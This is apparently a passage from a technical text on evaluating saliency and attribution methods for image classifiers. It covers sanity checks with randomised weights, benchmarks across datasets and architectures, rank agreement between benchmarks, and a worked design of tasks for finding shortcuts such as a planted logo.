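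*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that a variant of guided backpropagation fails the check for one of the tested detectors in particular, so failure depends on the network as well as the explanation method.

### Revised checks

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tries to repair the test. One version, Smooth MPRT, averages the heatmaps from 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. It also randomises the layers from the input upwards, so that no trained layers remain beneath random ones.

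Averaging can reverse the result of the test. Suppose a method ignores the network, and 70 per cent of the variance in each of its maps is speckle that differs from map to map, while the rest is the outline of the object. Two single maps correlate at 0.30, so the method appears to respond well to the change of network. If the speckle is independent across the 50 copies, averaging divides its variance by 50, from 0.70 to 0.014. The correlation rises to $0.30/(0.30 + 0.014)$, or 0.96, and the method correctly fails the test.

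In the real experiment, averaging raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods considerably and hardly affected guided backpropagation. This supports the complaint about noise, but noise doesn't explain most of the gap between methods, because averaging reduced the largest difference in SSIM only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on a VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet-18.

The other version, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values of each heatmap $e$ into bins, computes the entropy $\xi(e)$ of the resulting histogram, and measures how much the entropy rises when every weight is random:

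$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is the heatmap for the randomised network. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. Hedström and colleagues reason that a random network has less definite outputs, so a faithful heatmap of it should be less orderly. On this score guided backpropagation ranks above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. A random map scores lower than it did in the original test, though in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranks below the random map.

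The entropy of a histogram does not depend on where the values are in the heatmap. If a heatmap marked the animal before the reset and an equally large, equally bright patch of snow afterwards, its entropy would be the same and the method would score 0, although the map had changed completely. A faithful map of a network that responds to nothing would be blank, and its entropy would fall. Efficient MPRT removes the advantage of noisy maps, but it can therefore penalise methods that respond correctly.

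Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the three versions from 0 to 1, based on whether their results stay the same under slight disturbances and change under severe ones. The revised versions usually scored higher than the original, but all the scores were between about 0.5 and 0.75, and many of the differences were within the noise. Every method they tested produced at least somewhat different maps when the weights were random, so all of them pass if the only requirement is that the map depends on the network. No method was best across the networks and datasets.

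Researchers still use the 2018 check in its original form. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) resets the layers from the output down and treats low correlation between the maps as evidence that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Low correlation is consistent with that, but random maps would also have low correlation.

A more informative test compares two trained networks, as Yang and Kim's contrast score does. On Yona and Greenfeld's pictures, one network would be trained to classify the digit and the other the shape. Suppose two methods put these shares of their heatmaps on the digit (the numbers are invented).

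| | Network that names the digit | Network that names the shape | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Method B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

On the digit task alone, A scores higher than B, 0.70 to 0.50. But A puts nearly as much on the digit when the network does not need it, so most of its score comes from the digits being conspicuous. B's maps depend more on the network. A random map, which passes the 2018 check, would average a difference of zero. The difference should accompany the ordinary score rather than replace it, because a method with shares of 0.35 and 0.05 would have the same difference as B while marking mostly the wrong pixels.

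### What a tie means

When gradients and guided backpropagation both pass Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, the two methods may be equally good, or the tasks may be too easy to reveal a difference. Any tie is ambiguous in this way. If the tied scores are near the lowest possible, it may also be that no method could have succeeded.

The designer can find out how fine a difference the task detects by scoring maps of known quality. In a constructed task, one can mix the reference map $R$ with a random map $N$ in fixed proportions:

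$$D_q = q R + (1-q) N$$

The task should rank $D_{0.6}$ above $D_{0.5}$, and $D_{0.5}$ above $D_{0.4}$, with the same number of pictures and networks as in the real comparison. If it can't, it isn't sensitive enough to detect differences of that size between real methods. Using more pictures or networks may help, as may a score that uses the whole heatmap instead of its brightest point. A removal test has no reference map, so the designer can instead damage the maps of whichever method scored best. This check covers only the sensitivity of the score and the size of the sample, not whether the reference answer is right.

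| Real methods | Maps of known quality | Likely reason for the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Similar scores, well above the floor | In the right order | The methods are about equally good at this task |
| Similar scores, well above the floor | Not in a clear order | The task is too blunt |
| All near the ceiling | In the right order | The task is too easy |
| All near the floor | In the right order | The methods fail, or the network doesn't use the intended cue |
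| All near the floor | All near the floor, even the undamaged reference map | The score or the processing makes success impossible |

Even when the task is sensitive enough, a non-significant difference doesn't prove that two methods are equal. The designer has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and check that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin in both directions. If a difference of 0.05 in IoU would matter, the five retrained networks in the earlier example leave the question open, because their interval runs from −0.01 to 0.07. An interval from −0.02 to 0.03 would justify calling the methods equal for practical purposes. Differences can also cancel out in an average, as they did when Sixt and colleagues' counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias but misled them about the background. The designer should therefore look at each group of pictures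 or each kind of cue before calling the methods equal.

If all the methods score near the floor, the first thing to check is whether the network uses the relevant region. If removing that region doesn't change the output, the methods may have been right not to highlight it. In a study with people, the designer can add a group that is told the answer in words, such as "narrow ears" for Colin and colleagues' foxes. If that group can predict the classifier's output, the task is possible and the heatmaps failed to convey the answer. Otherwise, the task is impossible for these participants, and no heatmap could have helped.

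## Whether a ranking on one task holds on another

A ranking of explanation methods can change with the images, the networks or the score, even when the task is sound and the differences between methods survive retraining. For example, plain gradients went from joint last among the real methods to joint first when Colin and colleagues moved from huskies to leaves, and the same methods ranked differently on BAM's three measures. Anyone using a published ranking therefore needs to know how far it is likely to hold for other images, networks and uses.

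### Other images

Gevaert and colleagues ran the widest test across images and published the final version of their benchmark in 2024. They count fourteen attribution methods, although their list names seventeen, and they ran them on eight datasets with three image sizes. Images are 28 by 28 pixels in MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing), 32 by 32 in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers), and 224 by 224 in the photograph datasets ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Places-365. From each dataset they took 256 images that the network had classified correctly, and on every score they tested whether each method did better than a random map.

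On MNIST, most methods beat the random map on nearly all the scores. On FashionMNIST, the Grad-CAM family, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and two other methods did clearly worse than the rest. On the two CIFAR datasets and all three collections of large photographs, Grad-CAM and its relatives, LIME and other methods that work with whole regions did better on some scores, while DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and another method that gives every pixel its own value did better on others.

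The clearest reversal is between DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT. DeepSHAP is based on DeepLIFT but needs much more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better on 60 to 80 per cent of the images by most measures. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on the handwritten digits of MNIST, DeepLIFT scored better on a majority of images by almost every measure. Testing only on MNIST would have suggested that the extra computation made the explanations worse.

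Even the check that compares a method's maps before and after the model's weights are randomised gave different results on different datasets. Gevaert and colleagues counted a method as failing if the rank correlation between the two sets of maps was above 0.2. XRAI, which sums integrated gradients over regions, passed on MNIST, the only dataset on which its inventors had run the check, but failed on others. Guided backpropagation failed on all eight datasets, while plain gradients and integrated gradients passed on all of them.

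Some of these differences come from the networks, which changed with image size, from a small network with two convolutional layers to a ResNet-18. But MNIST and FashionMNIST shared a network design and still gave different results. The three collections of large photographs, which also shared a design, gave similar results. A ranking from ImageNet is therefore a reasonable first guess for another collection of photographs with the same kind of network, but a ranking from MNIST is a poor guess for FashionMNIST or for photographs.

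Gevaert and colleagues conclude that practitioners should run a benchmark for each use. They suggest six steps: choosing a null method, selecting scores in a small pilot study, discarding methods that fail the check with random weights, scoring the rest on more images, testing them against the null method, and comparing the few best. This is practical because 256 images and a trained network are enough, and the images need no annotation.

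Two of the steps need care. In the pilot study, the developer keeps scores that rank the methods consistently from picture to picture, but a consistent score can still measure the wrong thing. A score that rewarded dark maps, for example, would give much the same order on every picture. The check with random weights favours noisy maps, as Binder and colleagues showed, and its pass threshold is arbitrary. In their worked example on ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues lower the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05, so a method with a correlation of 0.1 passes under one and fails under the other. DeepSHAP finishes ahead of Grad-CAM on some scores and behind it on others, and they conclude that the final choice depends on the developer's budget and needs.

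### Networks trained in different ways

Rankings have held up better across convolutional networks. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared nine attribution methods on twelve of them. Ten were ordinary and "robust" versions of five designs, from AlexNet to DenseNet-161, with the robust versions trained on images altered to fool them. The other two were ResNet-50s trained on a mixture of real and altered images. The study used 2,000 ImageNet images for each network, excluding any whose object filled more than half the frame.

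Averaged over the ten ordinary and robust networks, Grad-CAM and RISE were among the top three on all four scores: the pointing game, overlap with the object's box, insertion and deletion. Extremal perturbation was close behind. The same three methods led, in a different order, when the test included misclassified pictures. Nourelahi and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for an arbitrary convolutional network because it is also fast, taking 34 milliseconds per picture compared with 32 seconds for extremal perturbation.

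Plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP located objects significantly better on networks trained to be robust than on ordinary ones, while Grad-CAM showed no such difference. The maps may be less noisy, or robust networks may rely more on the object itself, but scores based on location can't distinguish these two possibilities.

A method's settings may also have to change with the network. For each network, Nourelahi and colleagues tuned the methods that work by hiding parts of the picture. One of these methods, which searches for a small mask that lowers the class score, usually worked best with 500 steps on ordinary networks but with 10 on robust ones. If they had kept the default settings, a badly tuned method could have looked like one that doesn't transfer.

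Insertion and deletion scores are unsuitable for deciding which of two networks has the better explanations, because they also depend on each network's confidence. Robust networks are less confident, which lowers both scores whatever the heatmap looks like. They therefore won on deletion and lost on insertion with every group of methods. Across networks, average confidence correlated at 0.88 with the average deletion score. This dependence on confidence is less of a problem for comparing methods when every method explains the same networks.

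### From convolutional networks to transformers

The August 2026 benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* includes a wider range of designs. Its eight networks are a ResNet-50 and seven newer ones, mostly vision transformers. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines information across them using a mechanism called attention. In ViT-B/16, every patch can attend to every other. Swin-B restricts attention to small windows, MobileViT combines it with convolutions, and the two EfficientViTs use a "linear" form that needs less computation.

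The table shows pointing game scores for five of the thirteen methods. The reference boxes are large, so a random point would score 0.61.

| Network | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
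| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.875 | 0.874 | 0.836 | 0.773 | 0.714 |

Grad-CAM ranks first or joint first on five networks but last on EfficientViT-B2, where it does worse than a random point. The likely cause is that linear attention spreads information over the whole picture before Grad-CAM uses it. In a check on 20 pictures, the final features of an EfficientViT varied only about half as much from place to place as Swin-B's. A failure of Grad-CAM is more likely than the network relying on the background, both because of this mechanism and because four other methods put their peaks on the object in about 90 per cent of cases.

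The results change again under a stricter score, the share of the heatmap's total that falls inside the object's exact outline. No method the benchmark scored this way exceeds 0.60, and a random map gets 0.18. Where Grad-CAM scores perfectly in the pointing game, its share is only 0.51 to 0.60. VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM's share on five of the eight networks.

The other scores favour other methods. RISE has the best average rank for stability under small changes to the picture, and LIME has the best for concentrating its heatmap in few places. A faithfulness score that correlates heatmap values with drops in the output stayed between −0.07 and 0.09 everywhere and didn't separate the methods, possibly because the benchmark took absolute values of every heatmap before scoring it. This removes the distinction between pixels that count for the class and pixels that count against it, which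 must weaken any correlation with the change in output.

The networks also differ in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, and *Does Explainability Transfer?* acknowledges that not every change in rank can therefore be attributed to architecture. Scores also depend on how a method is implemented. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM's instability score fell from 1.94 to 0.27 with a second implementation that read from a different layer. Some methods may therefore appear not to transfer because they were poorly adapted to the new network.

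The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. Nourelahi and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, and Grad-CAM also does well on those in the newer benchmark. Grad-CAM fails seriously in the pointing game only on models with linear attention, which the earlier study did not include.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

On ResNet-50, the five methods in the table rank in the order of its columns. On EfficientViT-B2, SmoothGrad comes first, followed by integrated gradients, occlusion, plain gradients and Grad-CAM. The differences in rank are 4 for Grad-CAM, 1 for SmoothGrad, 0 for occlusion, 2 for integrated gradients and 1 for plain gradients. Their squares add up to 22, so Spearman's correlation is

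$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 22}{5\,(5^2-1)} = -0.10$$

Without Grad-CAM, only occlusion and integrated gradients swap ranks, the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is $1 - 12/60 = 0.80$. Nearly all the disagreement comes from Grad-CAM. An evaluator who reports only the correlation hides this, and can raise or lower the correlation by choosing which methods to include.

The five methods form ten pairs, and five of these pairs keep the same order on both networks. The ResNet-50 result was therefore, on average, no better than a coin toss for choosing between two of the methods on the other network.

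Rankings of only a few methods can also agree by chance. Five methods can be ranked in 120 orders, and five of these have a correlation of 0.9 or more with any given ranking. Noise lowers the correlation even when the true order is the same. The evaluator can estimate this effect by splitting the pictures in half, ranking the methods on each half for one network, and correlating the two rankings. If the halves correlate at 0.95 but the rankings for two networks correlate at 0.35, the order of the methods differs between the networks. If the halves correlate at only 0.40, the evaluator needs more pictures before concluding anything about whether the ranking transfers.

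*Does Explainability Transfer?* reports an average correlation of 0.35 between the rankings from two networks, taken over all pairs of its eight networks, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.21 to 0.48. Unrelated rankings would have an average correlation of zero. The correlation for ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 is 0.17, which is higher than in the example because it covers more methods. So a ranking from one of these networks gives some information about the ranking from another, but not enough to choose a method.

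### What an average can hide

Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad have nearly equal averages in the bottom row of the table (0.875 and 0.874), but Grad-CAM is ahead by 0.30 on MaxViT-S and behind by 0.37 on EfficientViT-B2. The averages therefore don't help an engineer using either network choose between the two methods.

Averaging ranks instead of scores doesn't help. Among the eleven methods that work on all eight networks, SmoothGrad has the best average rank, at 2.94, compared with 4.06 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad is first or joint first on only two networks, but it never does badly. Averaging ranks also discards the size of the differences, so Grad-CAM's lead of 0.01 on ResNet-50 and its lead of 0.21 on Swin-B both count as small steps in rank.

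Either kind of average depends on which networks the evaluator included. If a second network that behaved like Swin-B replaced EfficientViT-B1, Grad-CAM's average score would rise to 0.91 and SmoothGrad's would fall to 0.86, even though the methods themselves had not changed. An average over tasks is meaningful only if the mix of tasks matches the mix the user will encounter, and a benchmark's list of networks rarely does.

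The spread of a method's scores can show that a ranking reverses on some networks. Nourelahi and colleagues found that Grad-CAM had the best average overlap with the object's box, at 62.3 per cent compared with 59.1 for extremal perturbation. But Grad-CAM's standard deviation was 14.2, compared with 2.5 for extremal perturbation. Grad-CAM almost certainly scored lower than extremal perturbation on some of the ten networks, and a cautious user who could test neither might prefer extremal perturbation because its scores vary less.

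An evaluator should publish every method's score on every task and state, for each pair of methods, how often and where their order changes. Grad-CAM beats SmoothGrad on five networks and loses on three, including both networks with linear attention, which is more useful for an engineer to know than either method's average score.

### A different kind of model

Many researchers now want to explain large vision-language models, which write answers to written questions about a picture. On these models, a method designed to explain an image classifier's score for a single class has to explain the probability of generated text instead. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested eleven existing methods on six such models, with questions such as whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart.

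Their reference answer has better support than a radiologist's outline alone. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly, editing the finding out of the marked region reversed the answer, and editing the rest of the picture did not change the answer. This left 3,940 cases across all models and two ways of answering. For one model, only 2.3 per cent of the questions remained when it answered directly. The results therefore describe only the minority of answers shown to depend on the marked region.

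Grad-CAM and integrated gradients did poorly on these cases. The table gives the average IoU, in per cent, for direct answers in three X-ray collections.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |

The bottom row can serve as a minimum baseline. Gradient-weighted attention captured nearly all of the marked region every time, but only because its boxes were very large. Grad-CAM scored lower than these boxes on two of the three collections. It beat integrated gradients on two collections and lost on the third.

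The ranking depends partly on how heatmaps are converted into boxes. When Xiong and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each method and model, the overall IoU of integrated gradients doubled from 13.2 to 26.4. Occlusion rose only from 20.4 to 25.8, so integrated gradients overtook it. The tuned methods still scored well below the researchers' own method, MedFocus, which reached 37.9. MedFocus blacks out one part of the anatomy at a time and reports the part that matters most, a procedure similar to the editing test that produced the reference answer. It also takes its list of body parts from ImaGenome, the collection on which it performs best.

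Grad-CAM was generally the best of the methods tested on CheXpert, so these results don't show that it fails on chest X-ray classifiers. Both comparisons used chest X-rays, but with different models and tasks, so a method's success on such images is not enough to recommend it for a new chest X-ray model.

### Other uses

Each evaluation score is a proxy for how well an explanation serves a particular use. Overlap with an outline suits a doctor who wants to find a lesion, and deletion suits an engineer who wants to know what would change the output. In the averages that Nourelahi and colleagues report for eight methods, the pointing game and box overlap, which both measure location, rank the methods similarly, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation between box overlap and deletion is about −0.2, and SHAP is best on deletion but seventh on box overlap. The deletion averages lie between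 0.05 and 0.08, so their order is uncertain, but the results don't support using one ranking in place of the other.

Rankings hold even less reliably on tasks that involve people, as Nguyen and colleagues found when they compared scores based on marked regions with participants' accuracy. A designer who makes a claim about how people use explanations therefore has to test the explanations with people at some point. Tasks without participants still help because they can show why a method failed.

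### A set of tasks for finding shortcuts

Suppose the park wants to know whether Grad-CAM, integrated gradients or feature visualisation is best for finding shortcuts in its animal classifiers. It uses a ResNet-50 and plans to switch to a Swin transformer. The claim to test is that an engineer who doesn't suspect a specific shortcut finds one more often with one of these methods than with the others. No single task can both support this claim and explain a failure, so the designer combines three tasks and runs each on both kinds of network.

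The constructed task tests whether an explanation changes with the network when the pictures stay the same. Each picture shows an animal and one of four symbols (a star, a ring, a cross or an arrow), pasted at random places on scenery. One network learns to name the animal and another to name the symbol. The designer confirms that removing the symbol reduces the symbol network's accuracy to chance and does not affect the animal network. Heatmaps are scored by the share of their total that falls on the symbol for the symbol network, minus the same share for the animal network. For feature visualisation, people match the image synthesised for each symbol class to one of the four symbols, and guessing is right 25 per cent of the time. The two scores are not comparable, so this task ranks only the heatmaps, while feature visualisation passes or fails.

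Half the symbols are white and half are black, because integrated gradients with a black baseline can't mark black pixels. Some are 64 pixels across and others 16, because each cell of Grad-CAM's grid spans 32 pixels. If a method misses only the black symbols or only the small ones, the designer should report that limit, but it doesn't show that the method ignores the network.

The planted fault tests whether explanations of a realistic classifier show evidence of a shortcut. The designer trains twenty networks of each design on photographs of ten kinds of animal in equal numbers. For ten of each twenty, the faulty networks, 90 per cent of the wolf pictures carry a camera maker's logo and no other pictures do. For the other ten, the sound networks, the same logo appears on 9 per cent of the pictures of every animal, so these networks are also trained on the logo but it doesn't help them identify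 the animal. Adding the logo to pictures of other animals should usually change the answer to "wolf" in the faulty networks and hardly ever in the sound ones.

Here all three methods can be scored in the same way. Each method gives each network a number for how strongly the explanations of "wolf" show the logo. For a heatmap, this is the share of the heatmap's total that falls on the logo. For a synthesised image, it is the output of a separate network trained to detect the logo, which the designer first tests on synthesised images with the logo pasted in. The method's score is the share of the 100 pairs of one faulty and one sound network in which the faulty one gets the higher number. Chance would give an average of 50 pairs, and a method needs at least 77 to differ significantly from chance at the 5 per cent level. With five networks of each kind, it would need 23 of 25.

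The human task tests the claim directly, on the same networks. Each participant has trained classifiers before and judges one network, without a warning or a list of options. Everyone sees twenty randomly chosen photographs with the network's answers. About two of the photographs carry the logo, whether the network is faulty or sound. One group sees nothing more, and three other groups each see one addition, either Grad-CAM maps, integrated gradients maps or synthesised images. A small fifth group also reads a sentence that names the cue, to check whether the task is possible. Participants write down what, if anything, the network wrongly relies on, and raters who don't know which group a participant was in decide whether the answer names the logo. The score is the share of participants who name the logo for faulty networks minus the share who name it for sound ones.

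If 20 per cent of people find the logo from the photographs alone and a useful method would raise this to 40 per cent, each group needs about 80 people to judge faulty networks, and more if answers vary strongly from network to network. Each group also needs the same number of people to judge sound networks.

| Task | Counts against Grad-CAM | Counts against integrated gradients | Counts against feature visualisation |
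|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | Marks even large symbols equally for both networks | Marks symbols equally for both networks, whatever their colour and the baseline | People can't match the images to the symbols |
| Planted fault | Fewer than 77 of 100 pairs in the right order | The same | The same, although the detector finds pasted logos |
| Human | No useful gain over photographs alone | The same | The same |

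The last row applies only if the confidence interval excludes a useful gain. Differing results between tasks can help explain why a method failed on one of them. If Grad-CAM orders 95 of the 100 pairs correctly but doesn't help people, its maps contain the evidence, and people either overlook it or see too few pictures with the logo. To find out which, the designer can show another group only pictures with the logo. If feature visualisation fails with the detector but helps people, the detector probably worked poorly on synthetic images.

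The logo is a small object with a fixed appearance, so a claim about shortcuts in general would also need a planted fault that has no particular location in the image, such as a yellow tint over every wolf picture. Heatmaps would probably fail on the tint. The designer should report that result separately, because averaging it with the logo result would hide a difference the park needs to know about.

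The report on such a comparison should give the results for each task and each kind of network, along with the scores of an edge detector and a central blob on the heatmap tasks. It should also list the layer used for Grad-CAM, the baselines for integrated gradients, the settings of the image synthesis, and the number of networks left out because they failed the checks. A rank correlation between the ResNet-50 and the Swin transformer would be pointless here, because three methods have only six possible orders and two unrelated rankings would be identical one time in six. The differences between each pair of methods, with their confidence intervals, are a much better guide to whether a result from the park's present classifier will hold for its next one.
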